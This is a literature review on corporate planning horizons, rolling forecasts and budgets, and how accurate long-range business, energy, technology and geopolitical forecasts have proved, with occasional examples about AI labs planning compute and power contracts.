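Fewer researchers have tested the length of the horizon itself. *Strategic planning in smaller enterprises* (2006) surveyed 290 small Austrian companies on how far ahead they planned, how formal their planning was, which planning tools they used and how often they checked their progress. Only formality predicted whether a company was in the growing group. The study measured growth only by the number of employees, and because it divided the companies into just two groups, it could not distinguish slow growth from rapid growth.

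The horizon may still matter despite this result. In the models of production planning, the best horizon depends on a company's costs and lead times, so a bakery may need one year and a vineyard ten. If some companies plan too far ahead and others not far enough, the two errors can cancel out in an average.

Souder, Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *A Behavioral Understanding of Investment Horizon and Firm Performance*, reduced this problem by comparing each company with others in its industry. They also measured horizon differently, as how long a company expected its buildings and equipment to last. They calculated this by dividing the assets' original cost by the yearly depreciation, the charge that spreads that cost over the assets' expected life. If a company's equipment cost $120 million and it records depreciation of $10 million a year, its investment horizon is 12 years.

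Souder and colleagues' data covered about 2,300 American manufacturers from 1991 to 2011. The median horizon was 12 years, and industry averages ranged from 9 years for precision instruments to more than 21 for petroleum refining. They expected longer horizons to help only up to a point. For example, they say it is wasteful to buy a computer that will last three months, but also unwise to pay extra for one built to last 30 years, because it will be obsolete long before then.

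As expected, the predicted return on assets rose with horizon length and then fell. It was 1.8 percent for a company whose horizon was five years shorter than its industry's average, and 3.3 percent for a company at the average. It peaked at 4.6 percent for a horizon ten years longer than the average, and fell to 3.4 percent at twenty years longer. Because about 96 percent of companies had horizons shorter than the peak, Souder and colleagues warn against concluding that performance declines at very long horizons. They are more confident that the benefit of adding another year shrinks as horizons lengthen.

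Companies may invest for too short a time partly because they discount the future too heavily. Souder and colleagues cite surveys in which the average company used a discount rate about twice as high as finance textbooks recommend. Suppose a project costs $100 now and pays $200 in ten years. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the payment is worth $112 today, so the company should go ahead. At 12 percent, it is worth only $64, so the company turns the project down.

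A change in an accounting estimate can also make a company's horizon appear longer and its profit higher. If the company with $120 million of equipment decided that it would last 15 years instead of 12, the yearly depreciation charge would fall from $10 million to $8 million. Reported profit before tax would rise by $2 million, although nothing in the factory had changed. Souder and colleagues obtained similar results with operating cash flow, which excludes depreciation, so this effect probably does not explain the whole pattern.

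The relation was also much weaker when returns were averaged over five years. For a company at its industry's average, the benefit of one more year of horizon was about a sixth as large as in the main analysis. The researchers point out that companies buy new equipment during those years, and the original horizon figure does not include that equipment.

The life of a company's equipment is closer to a commitment period than to a planning horizon. The study therefore suggests that many manufacturers would benefit from longer-lived investments, but it provides little evidence about how long their written plans should be. Chips can quickly become outdated, so for an AI lab buying them, the example of the computer may be a better guide than this general result.

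None of this shows whether the long horizon or the good performance came first. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, call this the problem of "deep pockets", because companies that perform well have less need to worry about the short run. They addressed it by studying close shareholder votes on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Companies where such a proposal gets 50.1 percent of the vote should be much like those where it gets 49.9 percent, so which executives get the new incentives is nearly random.

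On the day of the vote, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 1.14 percentage points better than shares in companies that narrowly rejected one. At the companies that passed one, profitability and sales growth dipped slightly in the following year but increased in the long run. These companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents. In an earlier survey cited by Flammer and Bansal, 78 percent of executives said they would sacrifice a profitable project if it would make the company miss its quarterly earnings target, a tendency the incentives may have counteracted.

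Flammer and Bansal's study of shareholder votes on executive pay is the best evidence that a longer view causes better results, at least in companies with activist shareholders like the ones they studied. But the votes changed what executives were paid for, and nobody measured how many years their plans covered. Executives with the new incentives could have kept the same three-year plan and only stopped cutting research at the end of each quarter.

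### Do companies shorten their horizons when uncertainty rises?

Some of the evidence on uncertainty is about how much companies plan, which can increase while the horizon stays the same or gets shorter. Lindsay and Rue (1980) reported that large firms plan more in turbulent environments. According to Ensley and colleagues, Lindsay and Rue later found, with Boulton and Franklin, that planners in more hostile environments tended to use a more complete planning process. Small firms may respond differently because they have less money and fewer staff to spare for planning.

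Managers can also disagree about how uncertain their situation is. Javidan (1984), in *The impact of environmental uncertainty on long‐range planning practices*, studied American savings and loan companies, which specialize in mortgages, at a time of extreme uncertainty. How uncertainty affected long-range planning depended strongly on how top managers interpreted their environment. Two lenders in the same market could therefore plan differently because one saw a temporary disturbance and the other a permanent change.

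Surveys of large American companies offer some support for the idea that uncertainty shortens planning horizons. Kukalis (1988), in *Strategic planning in large US corporations*, surveyed 174 companies and found a trend toward slightly shorter planning periods. Masoud (1986), in *Design of Strategic Planning Systems in Large Corporations*, also used data from 174 companies and found that unpredictable change influenced the planning horizon. The matching sample sizes and similar questions suggest the two works may share a survey, so they should not count as independent evidence.

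*Determinants of Strategic Planning Systems in Large Organizations* (Kukalis, 1991) found that 115 large manufacturers planned more flexibly as their environments became more complex. Kukalis judged flexibility by the planning horizon and the frequency of reviews, so greater flexibility presumably meant shorter horizons and more frequent reviews. A complex environment is not necessarily uncertain, though, since a company can have hundreds of suppliers that always deliver on time.

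For *Rapid business and IT change*, Newkirk, Lederer and Johnson (2008) surveyed 161 executives responsible for information systems. Executives who reported more change in their business planned their systems further ahead, but change in information technology was unrelated to how far ahead they planned. The result surprised the researchers, who concluded that companies may not need to shorten their horizons when conditions change rapidly.

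Lead times might explain the difference. A company that is changing its business may have to replace its ordering and accounting systems, which can take years, so its executives have to plan at least that far ahead. A company with no such project could shorten its plan when conditions become harder to predict.

Newkirk and colleagues also found that companies with longer horizons tended to plan more thoroughly, and that more thorough planning was associated with a better match between a company's information systems and its business strategy. This result is more favorable to long horizons than the Austrian one, but the executives judged the match themselves, and the survey did not test whether a better match made companies more profitable.

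The surveys mostly compare different companies at one time, so they provide little evidence of what a single company does when its situation becomes less predictable. A company in a volatile industry may have a short horizon only because it can make its products quickly. Researchers who have studied planning inside companies, including the large oil producers, have been better able to see what managers change and keep when their forecasts fail.

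## Studies of rolling forecasts and planning inside companies

When sales fall short midway through the year, a company with an annual budget can leave the budget alone, rewrite it, or keep a second set of figures that it updates regularly. The second set is often a rolling forecast, a plan for sales, costs and cash that companies typically update every month or quarter. It usually covers 12 to 18 months, according to *The role of rolling forecasting in budgetary control systems* (Henttu-Aho, 2018).

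### How a rolling forecast works

Suppose a company that makes machine parts always forecasts its sales four quarters ahead. In April 2027, the finance department collects rough figures for the quarter that has just ended and finds that sales were $9 million instead of the expected $10 million. The sales managers explain that a large customer has cut its orders. The department lowers its forecasts for the next two quarters and adds one for the first quarter of 2028. It then works out how the new forecasts affect costs and cash, and senior managers decide how to respond, for example whether to put off hiring. The company repeats these steps in July.

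| Forecast made in | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | Q1 2028 | Q2 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | – | – |
| April 2027 | 9 (actual) | 9 | 10 | 12 | 11 | – |
| July 2027 | 9 (actual) | 8 (actual) | 9 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The company set its annual budget at $43 million in January and left it unchanged, but by July its forecast for the same year had fallen to $37 million.

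Many companies update their forecasts only as far as the end of the financial year. They add forecasts for the remaining months to the results so far, so they look nine months ahead in April but only three in October. Their managers mostly want to know whether they will still meet the annual target, and they may cut spending in December that would have paid off in March.

A rolling budget includes individual items such as each department's rent and travel, while a rolling forecast contains only the main figures. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, so a survey about one may include companies that use the other.

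The length of a forecast can also overstate how far ahead a company plans. Henttu-Aho notes that if a company forecasts five quarters (15 months) but discusses only the next one, its staff will probably put their effort into that quarter and pay little attention to the rest.

### The case against the annual budget

Beyond Budgeting is a movement of managers and consultants who want companies to give up annual budgets. Its best-known authors are Jeremy Hope and Robin Fraser, and one of its heroes is Jan Wallander, a Swedish banker who called budgeting "an unnecessary evil" in 1999. They argue that a budget takes months to prepare, goes out of date soon afterward and encourages managers to be dishonest. The complaint about time has some support from earlier studies reviewed in *Annual budgets and rolling budgets use in UK and Australian firms* (Bhimani, Sivabalan and colleagues, 2024), which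 put the average preparation time at three to four months.

A rolling forecast keeps figures up to date, but it doesn't make managers honest. To encourage honesty, companies that follow Beyond Budgeting separate targets from forecasts, as Statoil did. Henttu-Aho explains that these companies set targets and forecasts at different times and make the targets more flexible.

One reason to separate forecasts from budgets is that managers may understate a forecast that will become their budget. Suppose the sales manager at the machine-parts company expects to sell $43 million of parts and gets a bonus for beating the budget. If the forecast becomes the budget, forecasting $38 million makes the bonus easier to earn. Senior managers may suspect this and add 10 percent to every forecast they receive. That penalizes managers who gave honest figures and gives them a reason to lower next year's.

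Managers can also have a reason to overstate future sales, for example when they want money for a new factory. Head office cannot correct its managers' forecasts by adding or subtracting a standard percentage, because it would have to know what each manager hoped to gain.

Updating the figures every quarter can make this worse. If the machine-parts company lowered its target to $37 million in July to match the forecast, the sales manager could earn a bonus by selling $38 million of parts, $5 million less than the original target. If the company instead kept the target at $43 million and demanded an explanation for every gap, the manager might go on forecasting $43 million and hope for a good autumn. The finance department would learn about the shortfall too late to save cash.

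### Evidence that targets bias forecasts

*Uncertainty and Information Asymmetry in Budget Negotiations* points out that superiors cannot expect managers to reveal what they privately know when a bonus rewards those managers for low targets. The paper describes a laboratory experiment designed to separate the economic effect of a superior's uncertainty about future profits from its psychological effect. Only the psychological effect increased conflict in the negotiations and hurt performance. Companies may therefore suffer from suspicion between managers as well as from inaccurate figures.

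Managers' forecasts can be almost free of bias when nothing depends on them. *Budgets, Internal Reports, and Manager Forecast Accuracy* (Cassar and Gibson, 2008) used a compulsory survey in which Australia's national statistics office asked firms to predict their revenue for the current financial year. The answers were kept confidential from others in the firm, and no bonus or budget depended on them. Across 3,618 firms with fewer than 200 employees, the average difference between revenue and forecast was only 0.43 percent of the forecast when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to offset each other, and the median difference was 0.02 percent. Individual forecasts were often wrong, but firms were about as likely to guess too high as too low.

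The survey has no comparison group of managers whose bonuses depended on their forecasts, so it cannot show how much bias a target adds. It is still evidence against the idea that managers are simply optimists or pessimists by nature, at least in small firms and over a few months. If a company's internal forecasts all err in the same direction, it should probably look at its incentives before training its managers in forecasting.

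### What companies do in practice

Few companies have followed the Beyond Budgeting movement's advice to drop the budget. Bhimani and colleagues surveyed senior finance staff at 380 firms in Britain and Australia in 2015 and 2016. Of these firms, 95.5 percent prepared an annual budget, 29.3 percent prepared a rolling one, and fewer than 3 percent used only a rolling budget. Among the roughly one hundred firms that used both, 75.3 percent agreed that the two were equally important, and 71.1 percent said they linked the preparation of the two.

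Only 6.8 percent of the firms contacted responded, and companies that take budgeting seriously may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Still, that bias would have to be enormous to hide a widespread move away from annual budgets. Some companies that abandoned annual budgets have since brought them back after a change of managers or a crisis.

Respondents rated the annual budget as more useful for controlling resources, judging managers and forecasting earnings, and the rolling budget as more useful for supplying information for decisions. Only 15.6 percent agreed that managers faced penalties for missing rolling-budget targets, but 71.1 percent said that senior managers constantly stressed meeting them. Many firms had therefore not fully separated forecasts from targets. Better-performing firms were less likely to penalize managers, though a firm that is doing well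 also misses fewer targets.

Most firms with rolling budgets updated them monthly or quarterly, in almost equal numbers. Monthly users planned 51 weeks ahead on average and quarterly users 61 weeks. At each review, however, both groups reexamined only about the next 26 to 28 weeks. They seem to have added distant figures and then left them unchanged for several months, which is a reasonable way to save effort if no current decision depends on them.

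On average, 12.8 employees helped prepare a rolling budget and spent six days a quarter on it. If that means six days each, a firm uses about 77 working days a quarter, or more than 300 a year. Among firms without a rolling budget, 68.9 percent said preparing and updating one would take too long, while only 33.7 percent said the future was too hard to predict.

In *Should rolling forecasts replace budgets in uncertain environments?*, Lorain (2010) found that companies in Spain also used rolling forecasts and budgets for different purposes. More than 60 percent of companies responding to an online survey said changes in their environment made accurate budgets very difficult to prepare. Lorain also interviewed companies that already used rolling forecasts. The forecasts were very useful for managing cash and making daily decisions but could not replace the budget for evaluating and motivating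 staff. The sample was small, and Lorain did the research during an economic downturn, when managing cash would have been unusually important.

A fixed target helps motivate staff because they know what they have to do. In the machine-parts example, a target that drops from $43 million to $40 million and then to $37 million gives a salesperson little reason to work hard for the last few orders. Even advocates of rolling forecasts leave room for both methods. *Managing through change* (Player, 2009) recommends rolling forecasts as a supplement to existing methods, and in some cases as a replacement for less effective ones.

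### Whether rolling budgets work better under uncertainty

In an experiment reported in *Budget Type and Performance*, Haka and Krishnan (2005) asked 52 business students to act as plant managers, who had to estimate demand and decide how much to buy. They randomly gave each student either a rolling forecast or a fixed budget, and made demand either highly uncertain or fairly predictable.

The students with a rolling forecast made better decisions when uncertainty was high, while those with a fixed budget did better when it was low. Haka and Krishnan attributed the difference to learning and commitment. People who frequently update their figures learn more about a changing situation, but they are less committed to a goal that keeps moving. In a stable situation there is less to learn, so the loss of commitment matters more.

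Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys. It shows that updated figures can improve decisions. But it leaves out much of what makes budgeting difficult in a real company, because a student in an experiment cannot spend years building a reputation for cautious forecasts or compete with another department for money.

Bhimani and colleagues found that firms reporting high uncertainty were no more likely than others to have a rolling budget, or to update it monthly rather than quarterly. But among monthly users, firms with more uncertainty inside the organization planned less far ahead. *A study of the linkages between rolling budget forms, uncertainty and strategy* (Bhimani, Sivabalan and Soonawalla, 2017), an earlier survey of 182 firms with rolling budgets, also found some differences between monthly and quarterly users. Companies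 may therefore respond to uncertainty by adjusting the budgets they already have, and adopt rolling budgets for other reasons. In the later survey, the most important reason was that their executives already had the training and experience to use them.

### Whether rolling forecasts are more accurate

There is very little evidence on whether rolling forecasts improve predictions, although almost everyone in the business believes they do. In the British and Australian survey, more than 95 percent of respondents agreed that rolling budgets improve predictions, including those at firms that had decided not to use them. Nobody compared their predictions with actual results. The planning software vendor insightsoftware cites a 2021 survey in which almost half of the companies with rolling forecasts were accurate to within about 5 percent. In the same survey, companies with more automated rolling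 forecasts were only slightly more likely to be able to forecast a year ahead (14 percent, against 12 percent of the others).

It is also easy to test accuracy unfairly. The machine-parts company forecast fourth-quarter sales of $12 million in January and $11 million in July. If sales turn out to be $11 million, the July forecast will look better, but anyone forecasting in July would have had six more months of information. A fair test would compare forecasts of the same quarter, made on the same date, by similar companies with and without a rolling system.

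The Australian study of small firms is the closest to a study of rolling forecasts, although it didn't test them. Cassar and Gibson measured error as the gap between actual and forecast revenue, divided by the forecast. The average error was 15 percent, which is the error of a firm that predicts $1 million and takes in $1.15 million. The average error was this large even though firms made their predictions four or five months into the financial year.

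They then compared firms that only prepared budgets, only prepared internal reports on income and spending more than once a year, did both, or did neither. After allowing for differences such as size and how variable revenue was, preparing only a budget reduced forecast error by less than 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Doing both reduced it by about 1.8 points, making forecasts roughly 12 percent more accurate.

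The benefit was concentrated among firms whose revenue was hard to predict. In that group, firms with both budgets and reports had errors 3.6 points lower than firms with neither. Where revenue was easy to predict, neither practice helped. Well-run firms may be better at both reporting and forecasting, so the reports may not explain the whole difference. The study also recorded only whether a firm produced reports, not how often it produced them or how good they were.

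A rolling forecast requires regular reports, because a finance department has to gather recent results before it can update the forecast. Rolling forecasts could therefore plausibly improve accuracy when conditions are uncertain, mainly by making managers look at recent results. This is not evidence that adding another quarter to the end of the forecast makes the earlier quarters more accurate. The case for looking further ahead depends on lead times and on what a company has to decide now, as in the simulations of rolling plans.

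Companies also use the same forecasts differently. Henttu-Aho studied three industrial firms that had recently tried to improve their planning and found two approaches. In the reactive approach, managers waited for a gap between the budget and the results, analyzed it formally and revised their plans. In the proactive approach, they discussed what they expected and often acted before a gap showed up in the accounts. In the machine-parts example, proactive managers would start looking for new customers when the large buyer first mentioned cutting its orders, perhaps in February, while reactive managers would start in April.

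Henttu-Aho also found that forecasts helped managers set more demanding targets by showing them what results were likely to be achievable. This is a sensible use of forecasts, but once staff notice that an optimistic forecast leads to a harder target, they have a reason to forecast lower results, even if the company officially keeps forecasts and targets separate.

### Planning at the large oil companies

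Rolling forecasts seldom look more than 18 months ahead, which is too short for a company that builds things meant to last decades. Oil companies have long had this problem. An offshore field can take years to bring into production, and its owner cannot move it when the price falls. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, more than doubled again at the end of the decade, and then collapsed in 1986. Planners who were used to extending past trends could no longer rely on them.

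Grant (2003), in *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, studied how planning had changed at eight of the world's largest oil companies since the end of the 1970s. Despite the upheaval of that period, the companies kept formal planning, but they shortened their planning horizons and made the process less formal. Central planning departments shrank, and the managers of individual businesses took over much of the work. Discussion between those managers and head office became more important than before, while long written plans became less so. The plans contained less detail about what each business would do and more about the results it had to achieve.

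The purpose of planning also changed. The companies made many of their important strategic decisions outside the planning cycle, when an opportunity or a problem came up, and added them to the plan afterward. They used the planning process to give managers a common set of assumptions, coordinate the strategies of different businesses and hold each business to its performance targets. In what Grant calls "planned emergence", head office sets guidelines and demanding targets, and the businesses work out their own strategies within them. This is roughly a compromise between the positions of Ansoff and Mintzberg.

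Grant concluded that these systems helped the companies adapt and respond, but found little innovation or sophisticated analysis in them. The heavy use of targets also exposes the companies to the problem that Beyond Budgeting set out to solve. A manager who has to promise a return on capital for the next few years has a strong incentive to promise one that is easy to reach.

Some of the companies planned for uncertain prices with scenarios, which describe several possible futures instead of predicting one. Shell relied on them most. When it entered Russia in the mid-1990s, its managers worked through opposite assumptions about the energy market and about Russian institutions, including a future in which gas replaced oil as the main fuel. In that future, gas pipelines would matter more than oil pipelines, which was useful to know before investing in either. Managers can use such scenarios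 to see which investments would be worthwhile in several futures and which depend on a single guess.

Eight large companies are too few to establish whether shorter horizons improved results, and Grant did not compare them with similar companies that had kept longer ones. Unstable prices may not have been the only reason plans became shorter and simpler. Many large companies also cut their headquarters staff in the 1980s and 1990s and came under more pressure from shareholders, which could have had the same effect. The oil companies are still an example of businesses that kept planning through repeated forecasting failures and changed what they used the plans for.

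An oil company's investments last just as long when its plans get shorter, and petroleum refiners had the longest investment horizons in Souder and colleagues' data. A company that writes a five-year plan and builds a refinery for 20 years still has to form some view of the other 15. It can use scenarios or check whether the refinery would survive a long period of low prices, without forecasting sales for every year. An AI lab could treat a ten-year power contract the same way, keeping a detailed plan for the next year or two and separately testing whether it could still afford the contract if demand for computing was much lower than expected.

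## How accurate long-range plans and forecasts have been

The oil companies planned in less detail after their price forecasts failed, but the value of their oil fields still depended on prices decades ahead. Researchers can judge how much to trust such long forecasts by checking written predictions whose dates have passed.

A forecast can be wrong about level, timing or direction. Suppose an AI lab expects its customers' demand for computing to grow to 100 megawatts in 2030. If demand reaches only 80 megawatts, the lab was wrong about level. If demand reaches 100 megawatts, but not until 2032, the lab was wrong about timing. If demand falls because customers start running models on their own machines, the lab was wrong about direction.

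### Why errors grow with distance

Some forecast errors grow slowly because they partly cancel out. If demand is roughly stable and each year brings an unrelated surprise of about 10 percent up or down, the typical error grows with the square root of time, reaching about 20 percent after four years and 30 percent after nine. A mistake about the growth rate is worse because it compounds. A forecaster whose yearly growth factor is 10 percent too high will overestimate demand by 46 percent after four years and 136 percent after nine.

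A single event can also wreck a plan, and a longer plan gives it more chances to happen. If the event has a probability of f each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If there is a 5 percent chance each year that an invention makes a lab's site obsolete, the chance is 23 percent over five years and 40 percent over ten.

### Executives' forecasts

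Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, tested whether finance executives give forecast ranges that reflect how uncertain the future is. In 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011, they asked executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, to predict the return on the S&P 500 index of large American shares. They also asked for a low and a high figure, each with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall beyond it. The ranges should therefore have contained the actual return 80 percent of the time.

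Across more than 13,300 forecasts for the year ahead, the executives' ranges contained the actual return only 36 percent of the time. A company that prepared for every return within such a range would be unprepared in nearly two years out of three, instead of the expected one in five. In quarters when option prices implied that investors expected a volatile market, only 23 percent of the ranges contained the actual return, compared with 51 percent in calmer quarters.

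The executives also forecast the average yearly return over the next ten years. Most of those periods had not ended when the study appeared, so Ben-David and colleagues compared the width of the executives' ranges with the spread of past returns, after leaving out the best and worst tenth of those returns.

| Forecast | Executives' average range | Range of past returns, 1950–2011 | What $100 becomes in the executives' range |
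|---|---|---|---|
| Return over one year | −2.7% to 11.8% | −13.4% to 28.8% | $97 to $112 |
| Average yearly return over ten years | 2.2% to 11.6% | 0.1% to 12.5% | $124 to $300 |

The ten-year ranges were also too narrow, but by much less. They look narrower than the one-year ranges only because good and bad years offset each other in an average. Uncertainty about the level, shown in the last column, is far greater after ten years than after one. A planner who writes "growth of 2 to 12 percent a year" may not notice that, after ten years, the top of this range leads to more than twice as much money as the bottom.

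Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, so these results may be relevant to company plans even though predicting the market is not a finance chief's job. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the narrow ranges. The researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually, and executives who were far from the right answer (20) did not give narrower ranges than the others. Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the executives contacted responded, but the researchers found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to respond.

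Experience makes executives slightly less overconfident. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives through 12 years of the same survey. Executives widened their forecast ranges after market returns fell outside them, but not by enough. Their central forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, so their main fault was overconfidence.

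### Energy and economic forecasts

*Forecasting* (1978), by the political scientist William Ascher, was one of the first broad comparisons of forecasts with results. It covered population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Ascher found that forecasters' basic assumptions mattered more to accuracy than how sophisticated their methods were. Forecasters often kept an assumption after it was out of date, so a recent forecast made with a simple method could be more accurate than an older one from an elaborate model.

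In the 1970s, many forecasters assumed that American energy use would keep rising in step with the economy, as it had for decades. Then oil became expensive, and people found ways to use less of it. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) found that energy use in 2000 was at the very low end of the range forecast in the 1970s. Because the forecasters shared an assumption, averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

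Prices are harder to forecast than quantities. The US Energy Information Administration regularly checks its own projections, which have usually been much more accurate for total energy use than for oil and gas prices. Energy use stays fairly steady because buildings and machines change slowly, while a price can halve in months. An AI lab should therefore expect to forecast its site's electricity use in five years more accurately than the price of that electricity, unless its contract fixes the price.

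Economists can also be wrong about whether an economy will grow or shrink, even over short periods. Loungani (2001), in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?*, found that private forecasters had predicted only two of 60 recessions a year in advance.

### Company plans and large projects

No comparably large public record shows how companies' multi-year plans turned out. Companies keep old plans confidential, and if they revise a plan every year, it is unclear which version to grade. The small Australian firms in Cassar and Gibson's study were off by 15 percent on average in their one-year revenue forecasts, so a five-year revenue plan will presumably be less accurate.

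Large construction projects are better documented, because governments usually have to state a cost before they approve one. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Adjusted for inflation, the average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Almost nine projects in ten cost more than planned, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The same researchers later found that passenger forecasts for rail projects were on average about twice the actual numbers.

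These errors nearly all go the same way, unlike the finance chiefs' market forecasts or the Australian firms' revenue forecasts. This is probably because low cost estimates and high passenger forecasts help planners win approval for their projects. Flyvbjerg has argued that promoters often mislead deliberately. Selection could produce a similar pattern without dishonesty. If a government compares ten proposals and chooses the cheapest, it will tend to pick one whose planners have underestimated the cost.

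Data centers are more standardized than railways, so these percentages may not apply to them. But an executive who has to persuade a board to pay for a site has the same incentive to keep the estimate low, and a lab should be suspicious of any construction estimate from someone with that incentive.

### Technology forecasts graded afterwards

Many old technology forecasts are too vague to grade. The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed forecasts for ten or more years ahead in *How feasible is long range forecasting* and found it difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and even when a forecast was precise, the data needed to grade it might no longer exist.

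*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of forecasts affected their accuracy, using forecasts that named the year of an event. Only the forecasting method and the distance to the event had a statistically significant effect. The study counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. This allows an error of 18 months for a forecast five years ahead and six years for one 20 years ahead. Even with this wider margin, only 14 percent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter ones.

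Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. A planner who assumes that technology always arrives later than promised would have misjudged the direction of about half of these errors.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

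The gap is mainly due to how the two studies treated timing. Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would call the forecast entirely true. Fye and colleagues would call it a failure, because the drone came 15 years early and they would have allowed an error of only seven and a half years. The date matters a great deal to an army deciding when to replace its tanks, though it may matter little to one deciding what to research.

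Kott and Perconti also made the test easier by leaving out forecasts that were too vague to judge and by not counting important technologies that the forecasters had failed to mention. They call not counting missed technologies a serious limitation, since a country can lose a war to a weapon nobody predicted. However, they graded the forecasts two years early, which might have lowered the score slightly.

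By another measure, 89 percent of the forecasts pointed in a promising direction, meaning that the technology had advanced significantly and was still attracting research money. This is weak evidence of foresight, because research managers can keep paying for something that never works. Even so, the forecasters seem to have known much more about what engineers would work on than about when that work would succeed.

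Kott and Perconti summarize several other studies of long-range forecasts, including one that graded forecasts about mental health care and one by Halal that examined forecasts of when technologies would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. The table also includes *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), which graded predictions from a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener.

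| Forecasts | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dated technology events (Fye and colleagues) | Up to 10 years | 38–39% happened near the predicted year |
| Dated technology events (Fye and colleagues) | 11 years or more | 14% happened near the predicted year |
| Technology adoption (Halal) | 10 years | Average error between 1 and 3 years |
| 81 military technologies (Kott and Perconti) | 20–30 years | Average score of 0.76 |
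| 18 developments in mental health care | 30 years | 13 correct |
| 100 innovations (Albright) | 33 years | Under half judged good and timely |

The mental health result is less impressive than it looks, because the forecasters only had to say whether each development would happen, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 of the 18 right about one time in twenty.

Forecasts about computing did better than others in several of these studies. About 80 percent of the 1967 predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, communication and command scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright suggests that computers were already becoming cheaper and more capable at a steady pace in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This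 is encouraging for a lab forecasting the price of computing, but a steady trend in chips is not enough to predict what a model trained on them will be able to do.

### Geopolitical forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for studies in which political experts struggled to beat simple statistical rules. Most of their forecasts covered one to five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a smaller set that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change.

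The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast for an event that happened would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. For comparison, they also scored a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the change happened. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known that share in advance.

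| Distance | Nuclear status: forecasters | Nuclear status: benchmark | Borders: forecasters | Borders: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' errors grew as they looked further ahead, but so did the benchmark's, because more borders change in 25 years than in five. Comparing the two errors therefore gives a better idea of skill. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the benchmark's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth smaller at 25. On nuclear weapons, the forecasters were still much more accurate than the benchmark at 25 years.

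Specialists in nuclear proliferation did especially well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Expertise may help more in forecasting nuclear weapons, which take years of visible preparation, than in forecasting border changes, which a war or political collapse can cause quickly.

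Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the results do not show that people can predict world politics in general. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), but it counts against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead.

### The semiconductor roadmap

The closest industrial precedent for AI labs' roadmaps is the one that chipmakers published for more than two decades. An American trade group began it in the early 1990s, and from 1998 the industry in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced it jointly. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2013) covered the 15 years to 2028. Working groups revised the whole document every two years and usually updated only the tables of figures in the years between.

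The tables listed yearly targets, such as the size of a chip's smallest features, and colors showed how confident the experts were of meeting them. White meant manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it. Yellow meant they knew of a solution but had to develop it further, and a separate marking covered temporary workarounds. Red meant nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required. The industry called the red entries the "Red Brick Wall", and the 2013 edition tells readers to treat them as warnings, not targets.

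In an early-2000s edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), most of the red areas, which marked targets with no known manufacturing solution, began within five years. The companies were therefore publishing targets for the next 15 years while knowing how to meet only about the first third of them. This was reasonable because researchers could use the distant targets to see which problems they had to solve, and companies could wait before building factories for them.

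The roadmap had some important successes. Between 1998 and 2000, it described ways to improve transistors besides shrinking them, including new materials and a design that surrounds more of the channel through which current flows. By 2013, manufacturers were using these methods widely. *International Technology Roadmaps*, an account of the earlier American version, predicted that chips could keep improving for 15 to 20 years without hitting a major physical barrier, which also proved broadly right.

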